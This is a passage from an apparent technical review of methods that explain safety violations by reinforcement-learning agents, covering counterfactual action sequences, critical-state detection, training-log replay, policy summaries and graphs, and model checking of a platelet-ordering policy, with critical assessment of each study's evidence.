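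The highway agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes. ACTER searched the last five actions before each crash and found a valid alternative for 89% of the crashes. The simpler methods used rules to pick a single action, such as the one the agent was least certain about, and tried random replacements for it. They found valid alternatives for 15% to 53% of the crashes. ACTER changed about 1.5 actions on average, so part of its advantage may come from changing more actions.

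In a second task, growing a tomato plant, ACTER found an alternative for each of the 62 plants that died. Harvesting sooner was often enough to prevent the death. Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER's alternatives were the most robust in both tasks, but in the plant task they report a robustness of 0.0 for every method that found any alternatives, including ACTER. An earlier harvest ought to work in most weather, so the zeros may be a reporting error.

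ACTER's repeats justify the causal claim that, with the same starting state and the same random events, the original actions led to the crash and the new ones did not. They do not show that the original actions were mistakes, because braking three steps earlier might have avoided a crash that nobody could have foreseen. Gajcin and Dusparic go beyond their evidence when they infer from the 53% success of changing uncertain actions that uncertain actions were responsible for the crashes.

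The explanations did not help non-experts much either. In a study with 60 participants, half saw ACTER's alternative actions and half saw only which action to change. Both groups later identified the right action in new crashes about 42% of the time and found the right correction less than a fifth of the time. The group that had seen the alternatives was more confident in its understanding.

Saulières counts six works, including ACTER, that compare an agent's run with a counterfactual one. In some, the user proposes an action and the agent's policy chooses the actions after it, whereas ACTER fixes every action in the sequence. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same action, as policy risk and minimal risk do for "back" at E.

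*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the search for better action sequences to continuous actions, such as steering angles, and introduces a new measure of the distance between two sequences. It builds on 2021 work that searched for better runs differing from the original in at most $k$ actions, but does not need that work's causal model.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, change the policy instead of a single run. They build a formal model of everything the policy can encounter and use a model checker to compute the exact probability of a violation. They then extract each state-action pair that leads directly to a violation. They give each pair and a description of the environment to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which explains what went wrong and proposes another action. Finally, they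 recompute the probability with the policy forced to take the proposed actions.

They tested this on one simulated cleaning robot, with four events to avoid. The language model received the environment either as a plain description or in PRISM, a formal modelling language. For comparison, they also tried simply taking the policy's second choice in each of these states. The probabilities of the four events were:

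| Event | Original policy | Language model, plain description | Language model, PRISM | Policy's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

Rechecking confirmed an improvement for all four events with the plain description, and for three of the four with PRISM. But the second choice also helped with three events, so the language model's reasoning made a clear difference only for energy. The robot still ran out of energy in about 41% of runs. A description written for the energy problem reduced this to 26.5%, so the wording of the description mattered about as much as the method.

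The recheck supports the claim that the replaced actions contributed to the violations, because nothing else in the model changed. It doesn't test the language model's written explanations, since a good action can come with a bad reason. Gross and Spieker read the first 44 explanations for the energy problem and judged about three quarters to be correct, which they admit is subjective. The explanations also concern the environment, not the policy. For example, "the agent left a dirty room that nobody was taking care of" describes the error but doesn't show why the network made it. The method also repairs only the last action before a violation. For the robot, it would replace "forward" at E but never the decision at J to go there.

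### Finding the decisive step

To explain a violation in a run of several hundred steps, one first has to find the important steps. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the final reward from recorded episodes. The model's last layer gives each time step a weight, and the steps with the largest weights count as the most important. The method needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, so it can be used when the policy is not available. But it measures correlation, so the steps it ranks highest may not be the cause. For example, a car that is already skidding will very likely crash, so the skid predicts the crash well, although the decision that caused the crash came earlier.

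Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, intervene in the run. They leave the policy as it is and train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random different one. The mask has to replace many actions while keeping the average total reward close to the original:

$$\min\;\big|\eta(\pi_{\text{masked}})-\eta(\pi)\big|,$$

where $\eta$ is the expected total reward. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. In the video game Pong, the agent's moves hardly matter while the ball is flying away from it, but a random move just before the ball arrives usually loses the point.

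However, total reward is a poor guide to violations. Suppose someone replaces the robot's action once, either at J or at E, and there is no fall penalty. Replacing the short route with the long one at J lowers the expected return from 7 to 5, and replacing "forward" with "back" at E lowers it from 8 to 6. The two steps matter equally for reward, but only J matters for falls, because the replacement there removes the 10% risk, while a robot that turns back at E soon returns and steps forward. A mask could even raise the number of falls without changing the average reward, if the robot saved enough time. To explain a violation, such a method should train the mask on the safety cost.

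Later work has mostly used critical steps to improve training. *RICE* (2024) restarts an agent's training from the critical states that an improved version of StateMask identifies. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to several agents, which share the critical states they find. In its driving environment, the random replacement actions exclude manoeuvres that would cause a collision. This makes the perturbations safer but hides the states where a wrong action would be most dangerous.

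The newer methods also define a critical state differently. *CARL* (2025), which studies a language-model agent that searches for information, resamples only the action in one state and measures how widely the final reward varies. The values differed greatly across 294 states. This works for an agent that chooses at random, but every state would score zero for the robot, which always makes the same choice in a given state. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) instead trains an adversary to find the most damaging small disturbance of an action, and counts a state as critical if that disturbance makes failure much more likely. A narrow ledge would score highly even if the robot never slips there, so this measure finds fragile states, which need not be the ones where a particular run went wrong.

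*RMSWeb* (2026) also compares records, matching failed and successful runs of the same web task. It looks for the last point where the pages were similar but the agent's actions differed, with signs of a known type of failure nearby. This is a sensible way to collect training examples, and it produced about 4,500. It is less complete as an explanation, because some other difference between the two runs may have caused the failure. Returning to the matched state and trying both actions could settle that.

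All of these methods are difficult to check. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) points out that complex environments have no known correct answer to compare with. In simple mazes, people can mark the critical states by hand.

### Changing the training events

A counterfactual can also reach back into training. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, ask which recorded mishaps made a driving agent prefer one action to another. Their agent stores its action values in a table and learns by Q-learning. After each step it adjusts one entry:

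$$Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)=(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)+\alpha_t\,y_t,\qquad y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{b}Q_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1},b),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and the term with $\gamma$ drops out if the episode has ended. The training log records every such update. Starting from the same initial table and applying the same updates in the same order reproduces the trained agent exactly, so one can edit the log and compute the agent that would have resulted.

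Irfan and colleagues compare three versions. FULL keeps every update. SKIP leaves out the bad experiences, which are the updates that involve a collision, leaving the road, failing to yield or a similar event. NEUTRALIZE keeps these updates but removes the penalty for the event. An event that ended the episode still ends it under NEUTRALIZE, so they can separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the event itself.

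The agent drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, and learned in six stages. The last was a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Each version started from 40 positions that the agent had not used in training. The number of times it reached the goal was:

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
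| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the full task, removing the agent's bad experiences made it fail every time, and so did removing only their penalties. In the three stages where removal mattered, removing only the penalties did at least as much damage as removing the whole experience. This makes sense because an update without its penalty still rewards the agent for the distance it covered before the mishap.

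However, the edits affected about 22% of all updates in the full task, and Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so some of the collapse may come from the amount of editing. SKIP can also fail because it leaves a harmful action at its initial value, a problem that is not specific to driving. In a small cliff-walking task, the action that leads over the cliff had a value of −109 after normal training. Under SKIP it stayed at its initial value of 0, which was higher than the values of the alternatives, and the agent kept walking off the cliff until time ran out.

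For individual decisions, the method looks for a much smaller edit. Irfan and colleagues took runs in which SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed from a position where FULL succeeded. In each run, they found the last decision before the failure at which FULL would have acted differently, which gave 47 distinct decisions. For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralization would change FULL's choice. They found such a group every time, and in 46 cases the edited agent switched to the action that the failing agent had taken. A single bad experience was enough for 25 decisions.

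In one example, the agent preferred steering left and braking to driving straight on with the throttle open. The reason was an event in training episode 435, when driving straight from the same state had taken the car off the road. That one event had these effects:

| Log | Advantage of "left and brake" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| Event kept, penalty removed | 0.48 |
| Event removed | −1.49 |

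The value of driving straight is 32.53 with the event in the log and 41.65 without it. The penalty accounts for 5.66 points of the change in advantage, and the rest of the event, mainly the episode ending there, accounts for 1.97. Without the penalty, the agent would still have chosen to brake, but only narrowly. It is therefore accurate to say that the agent braked because it had once left the road here, but not that it braked because of the penalty, even though the penalty had the larger effect.

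Irfan and colleagues also checked whether other edits would have changed the decision. Removing the same number of bad experiences at random, away from the decision in question, never changed it, which is to be expected if the agent stores each state's values in separate table entries. A more demanding control removed ordinary, unpenalized experiences of the rejected action in the same state. This changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so the bad experiences were not always the only support for a decision.

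Another test examined whether the decisions mattered for safety. A failing agent drove up to the decision, and FULL then took over. FULL reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs. Without the bad experiences behind the decision, it failed in all 9. In the six runs where FULL failed, the car was one to four steps from leaving the road, too late for even FULL to recover. Nine runs are few, and Irfan and colleagues had already used their starting positions to decide when the agent could move on to the next stage of training.

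Because replay is exact, D'BEAST supports an unusually strong causal claim. Given this log and this initial table, the bad experience did make the difference. The claim does not extend to what would have happened had the car never left the road in episode 435. The agent would then have explored differently, and the rule-based teacher that helped to train it would have intervened at other moments, but replay keeps both fixed. Many decisions were also close, with a median gap of only 0.009 between the two best actions in the full task, which may be why such small edits could reverse them. Each stage was trained only once.

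D'BEAST mostly explains how an agent learned to avoid a violation. In the study, the edited agents fail, and the explanations concern what FULL would have done better. FULL itself missed the goal from 7 of the 40 positions in the full task, but the method was not used to explain those failures. The method would work poorly if the cause were something missing from training. For example, if a robot falls because it never encountered E, there is no bad experience at E to remove.

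The exact method also doesn't carry over to neural networks, where every update changes the values of many states at once. For these networks, research on training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the data it learned from, has to rely on retraining or estimates. Irfan and colleagues cite work from 2023 that retrained an agent without whole clusters of runs, including hazardous ones, and two methods from 2025 that estimate the influence of single experiences. One of these two methods deletes experiences with a harmful influence to improve the agent. The driving results show that choosing which experiences to delete by their reward is risky, because the most heavily penalized ones can be those that teach the agent to keep the car on the road.

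## Summaries and graphs of a whole policy

An explanation of one fall does not show an engineer where else the robot takes risks. To find out, the engineer could watch recordings of many runs, but most of each recording would be uneventful. Some global methods select a few short clips instead, and others group thousands of states into a diagram small enough to read.

### Choosing which moments to show

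Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, assume that a person will watch only a fixed number of clips and ask which ones to show. Their algorithm favours states in which the choice of action makes a large difference to future reward. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's best and worst action values there:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm was tested on agents that play a version of Pac-Man. It went through 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 states each. Once it had five, it replaced the least important clip whenever it found a more important one. The moments it rates most important often look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and can replace only that one. People picked the higher-scoring of two agents more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS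 clips than after watching random ones.

However, a gap in expected reward is a poor guide to violations, just as total reward is a poor guide to the decisive step. The robot's gap is 2 at both J and E. At E, it would still be 2 if the edge were safe or if falls were twice as likely, because a robot that turns back wastes only two steps and then crosses anyway.

At J, danger even makes the decision look less important, because it brings the value of the short route down towards that of the long one. If the probability of a fall is $p$, the short route is worth $8-10p$ and the gap between the two routes is $3-10p$. The gap is 3 for a safe edge, 2 for the actual one and 1 for an edge twice as dangerous.

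*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports the same problem in practice. Its method shows people what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In states with large value gaps, the agents had a strong incentive to return to their original path after one changed action, so the real and alternative runs looked almost identical. The researchers switched to another way of choosing states.

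A common variant measures the gap between the best and second-best actions. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses it as a baseline, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses it to build its summaries. The variant answers Amir and Amir's objection to their own formula, that a competent agent may never consider the worst action. For safety, however, the variant can be worse than the original. Suppose a robot on a narrow bridge has three actions, two that are equally good and one that takes it over the side. The gap to the worst action is large, but the gap to the second-best is zero, so a summary built on the variant would leave the bridge out.

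One could instead compute the gap from risk. The two kinds of risk then select different states:

| Gap computed from | J | E |
|---|---|---|
| Task value | 2 | 2 |
| Policy risk | 0.1 | 0 |
| Minimal risk | 0 | 0.1 |

Policy risk selects J, where a different action would change whether this robot later crosses the edge. Minimal risk selects E, where the dangerous step happens, rather than J, because a robot that enters E can still turn back and so both routes from J have a minimal risk of zero. An engineer would probably want clips of both places and would therefore need both measures.

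Clips of the right place can also miss the violation. If all five clips show the robot crossing at E, there is a 59% chance that none of them shows a fall. If one does, viewers still can't tell from the summary whether the robot falls in one run out of ten or one out of a thousand. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their summaries don't show how often events happen and that people may give single events too much or too little weight. They also point out that the importance scores come from the agent's own value estimates, so a weak agent may fail to recognise the states that people would care about. If a robot falls because it never learned about the edge, the same ignorance could keep E out of the summary.

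Later methods select or present the summary's material differently. *I Don't Think So* selects states in which two agents would act differently, which could help an engineer check what retraining has changed. If the retrained robot takes the long route, the summary would show J, but the engineer would still have to decide which choice is safer.

*From Actions to Words* (2025) introduced SySLLM, a method by Ben-Porat, Amir and colleagues that uses prose instead of clips. SySLLM converts recorded runs into structured text, and a language model then writes a summary of the agent's goals and behaviour. The summary can state a general pattern that a viewer would have to infer from clips. But it can accurately report a fall only if the recorded runs contain one, and a summary of general patterns could easily leave out a single fall.

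### Grouping states into a graph

A graph keeps the order of events, which matters because a violation often begins several steps before it happens. Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced Abstracted Policy Graphs in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Each node is an abstract state, which is a group of similar states, and the arrows give the probabilities of moving between groups. The method needs a learned value function and a set of recorded steps, and it works only for policies that always pick the same action in the same state. Saulières lists it among nine methods that use a graph to stand in for a trained policy.

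*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to policies that choose actions with some randomness, and added descriptions in plain English. It first records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, storing the state, the action, the next state, the value of the state and the entropy of the policy for each step. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, and is zero when the policy always picks the same action in that state.

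A clustering algorithm called CLTree then groups the steps. It scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to separate them. The regions where real points dominate become the clusters. Because the result is a tree, moving up a level merges clusters and gives a smaller graph, and moving down a level splits them.

CAPS chooses the level with the lowest total of three penalties. For a set of clusters $C$, the total is

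$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big(V(c)-\hat V(c)\big)^2+\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}H(\Pi(c))+\alpha|C|.$$

The first term penalises graphs that predict values badly. $V(c)$ is the average value of the states in a cluster, and $\hat V(c)$ is the value implied by the graph's arrows. The second term is the average entropy of the actions taken within a cluster, which is low if the agent acts the same way throughout. The third term penalises size, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each extra node.

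The published formula for the implied value leaves out the reward earned on the way:

$$\hat V(c)=\gamma\sum_{c'}P(c,c')\,V(c').$$

Omitting the rewards matters in the robot example. With J and E as separate nodes, the graph is exact, but the formula implies values of 8 for J and 0 for E, when the true values are 7 and 8. The average squared error is 32.5. Merging J and E into one node with an average value of 7.5 reduces the error to about 14. The merged graph still scores better after the entropy term is added, even though it hides the decision to approach the edge. With the rewards included, the exact graph has no error and the merged one has an error of 0.06. The software may well include the rewards, but anyone who implements CAPS from the paper should add them.

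Next, CAPS draws arrows between the nodes and labels each with the probability of that move, the agent's action and how often the agent took it. The probability of moving from one node to another is the share of recorded steps in the first node that led to the second. In the robot example, J would have one arrow, to E. If the sample matched the true rates, "forward" from E would lead to the goal with probability 0.9 and over the edge with probability 0.1.

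CAPS builds the labels from simple statements supplied by the user, such as "the car is moving fast", each with a test that is true or false in any state. It puts a statement in a node's label if the statement holds in more than a preset share of the node's states. The user also sorts the statements into groups whose members exclude one another, such as "fast" and "slow". CAPS joins two statements from the same group with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated within the node, and with "or" otherwise. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah used only statements that held in every state. McCalmon and colleagues found that it often produced no label, probably because a single exception ruled out a statement.

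Rare states can be the important ones for safety. If a node contains 100 states and the robot is beside the drop in five of them, a rule that requires half of the states to agree will leave the drop out of the label. A label also can't include wet floors if nobody supplied a statement about them. The correlation rule fails even in what should be the easiest case, when two statements hold in every state of a node, because neither statement varies and their correlation is therefore undefined.

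McCalmon and colleagues illustrate the method with Mountain Car, where a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand slope but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. In the graph, the car alternates its actions near the bottom to build momentum, climbs the left slope, then stops accelerating and lets the descent carry it up the other side. A newcomer would probably not guess this strategy, and the graph makes it fairly easy to follow.

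CAPS also highlights critical nodes, where "critical" means that the agent is decisive, whether or not the situation is dangerous. For stochastic policies, CAPS highlights the 10% of nodes with the lowest average entropy. These could include nodes where the agent confidently steps towards a drop as well as nodes where it confidently walks down an empty corridor. For deterministic policies, CAPS uses the gap between the best and worst action values, which has the weakness described above.

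Any such graph may also contain paths that the agent can never follow. For example, a robot might start at either of two doors that open onto the same corridor. From the left door, it keeps to the left wall and turns off before the edge, while from the right door it keeps to the right wall and continues to E. Merging the corridor into one node creates a path from the left door to E, apparently with probability one half, even though the robot never takes it. Someone using the arrows to trace the cause of a fall could therefore blame the wrong door.

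*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) later added counterfactuals to CAPS. Other later work deals specifically with safety. Rieder and colleagues explain the decisions of shields, and xSRL adds risk to the CAPS graph.

### Adding risk to the graph

xSRL takes the two critics that explain single actions and averages their estimates over each node $B$. If the node contains $n$ states, its risk is

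$$\bar Q_{\text{risk}}(B)=\frac1n\sum_{s\in B}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

and its task value follows in the same way from $Q_{\text{task}}$. Shefin and colleagues write the result as if it belonged to a particular action, but the formula averages over all the actions the policy might take, so each node gets one pair of numbers. For the robot, J would show a task value of 7 and a risk of 0.1, and E would show 8 and 0.1. An average can also hide one very dangerous state among many safe ones.

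The graph also marks arrows as task decisions or safety decisions, but only for agents that have a separate safety policy. Shefin and colleagues add one by turning the risk critic into a shield. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)>T_{\text{safety}},$$

a second policy, trained only to avoid the safety cost, replaces the action. The threshold $T_{\text{safety}}$ has to suit the environment. This repairs the agent without retraining its task policy, and it leaves a record of which policy chose each action. xSRL labels each arrow after whichever policy made more of the decisions in the node it starts from.

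The labels are therefore useful for showing which component acted, but they don't quite show why the agent acted. If a task policy learned to avoid drops because of a penalty, even a purely cautious move would get a "task decision" label. If the safety policy makes 51 of 100 decisions in a node, the label is "safety decision" even though the task policy made the other 49.

With a threshold of 0.05, the shield would stop the robot from taking the short route at J. If someone placed the robot at E, the shield would reject "forward" and the safety policy would turn the robot back. The repaired robot never falls, but the critic still gives both actions at E a risk of 0.1, because it estimates risk under the original policy, which would cross the edge later. A graph of the repaired robot that reused these estimates would show a danger that the repair removed.

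### How closely the graph matches the agent

Shefin and colleagues measured the fidelity of their graphs on Navigation 2, a simulated task in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The basic agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They tested it alone and under an attack that replaced some of its actions with harmful ones.

They also tested three safety methods. Two of them, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, give the SAC agent a separate safety policy. AdvExRL trains this policy to behave as differently as possible from an adversary that seeks out violations. RRL-MF uses the backup policy from a version of Recovery RL. The third method, SQRL, trains a single agent on the task and the safety constraint together.

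For each agent, Shefin and colleagues simulated about 2,000 steps and averaged the scores over five graphs. The first two scores in the table are normalised errors in the risk and the task value, so lower is better. The other two are the shares of steps for which the graph gave the right action and the right policy, so higher is better.

| Agent | Risk error | Task value error | Action | Policy selection |
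|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no attack | 44.5% | 30.4% | 63.4% | – |
| SAC, under attack | 43.1% | 39.2% | 42.8% | – |
| AdvExRL | 33.2% | 32.6% | 34.25% | 59.2% |
| RRL-MF | 48.4% | 27.4% | 31.7% | 94.7% |
| SQRL | 62.8% | 25.6% | 32.4% | – |

Shefin and colleagues claim in their introduction that the graphs have less than 33.5% error in risk estimation, even under attack. Only AdvExRL meets that figure. The attacked SAC agent has an error of 43.1%, and the five agents average about 46%. The introduction seems to present the best result as a general one.

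The action scores are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the graph to check a repair. For all three safety methods, the agent's action differed from the one the graph indicated in about two thirds of the steps. Some loss is expected, because two policies may act in the same node and one arrow can't capture both. But this makes the graph least faithful for the agents whose safety an engineer is trying to confirm. The table also gives no score for guessing, so it is hard to tell how informative a 32% match is.

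RRL-MF's 94.7% for policy selection looks much better, but Shefin and colleagues attribute it to the task policy taking most of the actions. If the task policy takes 95% of the actions, a graph that labels every arrow "task decision" will be right 95% of the time and miss every intervention by the safety policy. AdvExRL's 59.2% is more informative but less encouraging, because always naming the more active of two policies scores at least 50%. A separate score for the steps in which the safety policy acted would be more useful than either number.

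The risk errors compare the explanation's estimates with the values "produced by the agent's policy", which could mean either the critic's output in each state or the safety costs the agent went on to incur. If they are the critic's outputs, a low error would show only that averaging over a node lost little information, and the error could be low even if the critic underestimated every danger.

Shefin and colleagues conclude that separate safety policies make risk easier to explain. They suggest that SQRL's high error comes from training for the task and for safety together, and that AdvExRL's low error comes from a better safety policy. The evidence for this is weak, because RRL-MF also has a separate policy, yet its risk error is higher than that of the SAC agent, which has no safety policy. The three methods also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of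 separating the policies.

### Testing and repairing the weak points

An engineer can also use a graph with risk estimates to choose where to test an agent. Shefin and colleagues recorded 500 runs of the SAC agent and used the graph to find the riskiest nodes. They then recorded another 500 runs in which an adversarial policy, trained to cause violations, chose some of the actions in those nodes. Comparing the two graphs shows where bad actions do the most damage.

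According to their introduction, the attack reduced the agent's safety by about 72% when it affected half of the targeted states. Their description of the experiment lists rates of 0, 25, 75 and 100% but not 50%, so it is unclear where this figure comes from. Safety here means the share of the maximum run length during which the agent acts safely, not the share of runs without a violation. Two agents that collide in every run can therefore get different scores if one collides later.

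The attack did the most damage to the SAC agent with no safety method. AdvExRL was the safest and lost little safety or success, while RRL-MF and SQRL fell in between. The shield with AdvExRL's policy therefore seems to have made the agent more robust to this attack. But the adversarial policy came from the same earlier work as AdvExRL, whose safety policy learned by moving away from such an adversary. The attack may have suited AdvExRL better than the other two methods, and a different kind of disturbance could change the ranking.

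The experiment varied the strength of the attack and the repair but always chose the targets the same way. Almost any agent will do worse if an adversary controls some of its actions. To show that the graph finds real weaknesses, one would also have to attack the same number of randomly chosen states and check whether the damage was smaller.

A more basic limit is that the drop under attack shows only how much worse an agent could behave than it normally does. The robot already takes the most harmful actions, the short route at J and the step forward at E, so the attack changes nothing and it still falls in 10% of its runs. An agent with no drop may therefore be robust, or it may already be making the worst choices, and only its ordinary violation rate distinguishes the two.

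### What a sample of runs leaves out

All of these summaries and graphs are built from recorded behaviour, which may not include rare violations. If runs are independent, the formula that gave 59 runs for a 5% violation rate also gives the probability that a recording contains no violations.

Suppose an agent violates its constraint in one run out of 1,000. A company that operates 1,000 robots running this agent, each making one run a day, should expect about one violation a day. But xSRL's 500 recorded runs would contain no violation with probability $0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$, so the graph would more likely than not show an agent that never fails.

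To have a 95% chance of recording at least one violation, an engineer needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

runs. As a rule of thumb, this is three divided by the violation rate. The sample sizes used by the methods above fall well short for a rate of one in 1,000:

| Sample | Chance that it contains no violation |
|---|---|
| CAPS, 500 steps as five runs of 100 steps | 99.5% |
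| HIGHLIGHTS, 50 runs | 95% |
| xSRL, 500 runs | 61% |
| 3,000 runs | 5% |

If a policy commits a safety violation in one of every 1,000 runs on average, an estimate from 500 runs will be either zero or at least one in 500, which is double the true rate. Recording ten violations, which is still few for finding a common cause, takes about 10,000 runs on average.

Even if the sample includes a violation, later stages of the method can hide it. If runs last 100 steps, a single fall in 500 runs is one step among 50,000. The clustering may put it in a large node of ordinary steps, where it barely changes the average risk and is too rare to appear in the node's label. An engineer who knows which runs ended in a violation should therefore keep them as a separate group rather than rely on the graph to show them.

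Forcing the agent into dangerous states produces violations much faster, and the risk critic can learn from such runs because the chance of falling after "forward" at E is the same however the robot got there. But these runs can't be used to estimate the arrows leading to E, which are supposed to show how often the agent goes there by its own choice. That choice may be the whole explanation for a rare violation, and only ordinary runs contain evidence about it.

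## Explaining a policy with a model checker

A rare violation can be missing from every recorded run. If someone has written a formal model of the environment, a model checker can still find the violation, because it calculates probabilities over all the states the policy can reach. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that does this for trained neural networks. Later papers use the tool to study why a policy is safe or unsafe.

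### From a policy to a Markov chain

COOL-MC needs a trained policy, a property to check and a model of the environment as a Markov decision process. The user writes the model in the PRISM language as rules that give each action's possible results and their probabilities.

COOL-MC starts in the model's initial state and queries the policy for an action. It adds only the states that this action can lead to, then does the same in each new state. It skips states that it has already visited or that don't matter for the property. The result is a Markov chain, which COOL-MC passes to an existing model checker called Storm.

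For the short-route robot, the tool starts at J, where the policy picks the short route, and adds E. At E the policy picks "forward", so the tool adds the goal with probability 0.9 and the fall with probability 0.1. The cells of the long route never enter the chain. The probability $x_k(s)$ of a violation within $k$ steps of state $s$ is then

$$x_k(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a violation,}\\ 0 & \text{if } k=0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not,}\\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,x_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

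From J, the formula gives a fall probability of 0 for one step and 0.1 for two. If the robot fell once in a billion runs, the formula would give that probability too, without anyone having to wait for a fall.

Users write their questions in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. One query from a study of a blood bank is

$$P_{=?}\big(\Diamond^{\le 200}\,\textit{empty}\big).$$

The diamond means "eventually", so the query returns the probability that the blood bank's platelet stock is empty at some point in the next 200 steps. Writing $P_{\le 0.05}$ instead turns the query into a yes-or-no check that this probability is at most 5%.

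### An ordering policy for a blood bank

Another paper titled *COOL-MC* (Gross, March 2026) studies a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets keep for about five days, so a bank that orders too many wastes them and one that orders too few may have none for a patient. In the model, the policy orders between 0 and 30 units each weekday and nothing at weekends, and each order arrives the next morning. The bank meets random demand with its oldest units first and throws away any that expire. In training, the penalty for each missing unit was five times the penalty for each expired one.

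The policy is a neural network that receives the day of the week, the pending order and the number of units with one to five days left, written $x_1$ to $x_5$. Gross compared its results with the best that any policy could achieve in the same model:

| | Trained policy | Full model, best possible |
|---|---|---|
| States | 5,209 | 1,684,220 |
| Transitions | 41,987 | 20,369,593 |
| Stockout within 200 steps | 2.9% | about 0.00000003% |
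| Full inventory within 200 steps | 1.1% | 0 |

The sizes on the left are for the stockout query; the chain for full inventory is slightly smaller. The policy meets a 5% limit on stockouts. Each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. Gross found that the risk kept growing with the time horizon, up to 400 steps. At that rate, the bank would have roughly a 10% chance of a stockout in a year.

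The right-hand column shows the minimal risk from the initial state. The two minima may come from different policies, since a policy that never orders anything would never fill the store. Even so, the comparison shows that the bank's stockout risk could be lower than 2.9% under the same demand. The policy's choices raise it to that level, perhaps because the policy was trained to keep costs low.

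These answers are exact, but only for the events as the model defines them. "Empty" means the stock count is zero, and in the model an order arrives before the next count. If demand on a Wednesday exceeds the stock while an order is on its way, some patients go without platelets but the count never reaches zero. The 2.9% therefore leaves out shortages on any day with an order pending. It mainly covers weekends and other days without an order, which a hospital manager would probably not guess from the word "stockout". Similarly, a full store indicates only possible waste, because it may not contain any expired platelets.

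Gross also calculated the probability that stock stays at five units or more until it suddenly runs out. It was 1.5%, about half of the total stockout risk. Gross concluded that the other half of stockouts follow a gradual decline, which would give staff time to react. But the query excludes every run in which stock was ever low. If stock runs low in the second week, recovers and then drops to zero overnight in the tenth, the query doesn't count that stockout as sudden. At least about half of stockouts are therefore sudden, and staff may have useful notice of fewer than the study suggests.

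### Removing or changing an input

These figures don't explain why the policy runs out of platelets. One way to look for a reason is to remove an input and check the policy again. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) set all the network weights that lead out of an input to zero, rebuild the chain and repeat the query. In a grid world with moving obstacles, removing one coordinate cut the probability of avoiding a collision for 100 steps from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi task, the taxi still completed two jobs with probability 1 after they removed one coordinate of the passenger's location.

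The method measures the effect on the violation, whereas feature attribution usually measures the effect on the network's output, and these effects can differ. A third *COOL-MC* paper (2026) studies a policy that maintains three bridges for 20 years. The policy's output was more sensitive to the condition of bridge 1 than to that of the other two. But giving the policy a three-level rating for bridge 1 instead of the usual ten-level one left the probability that any bridge would fail at about 3.5%.

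For the platelet policy, removing inputs changed the two risks as follows:

| Removed input | Stockout risk | Full-inventory risk |
|---|---|---|
| Units with five days left, $x_5$ | +1,048% | −3% |
| Units with four days left, $x_4$ | +883% | +22% |
| Units with one day left, $x_1$ | slightly lower | +37% |
| Pending order | no change | no change |

Without $x_5$, the stockout risk rises from 2.9% to about 33%. Gross concludes that the policy relies on fresh stock to prevent stockouts and mostly on old stock to avoid overfilling the store.

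That may be right, but a zero weight makes the policy act as if there were no fresh units, not as if the number were unknown. One would expect such a policy to order more and run out less often, but the opposite happened. The bridge study describes a rule that could explain this. If a policy picks an unavailable action, the simulator uses the first available action instead. If the same rule applied here, a policy that underestimated its stock and ordered more than the store could hold would end up ordering nothing. The rise to 33% would then come largely from the rule. Recording what the altered policy tried to order would show whether this happened.

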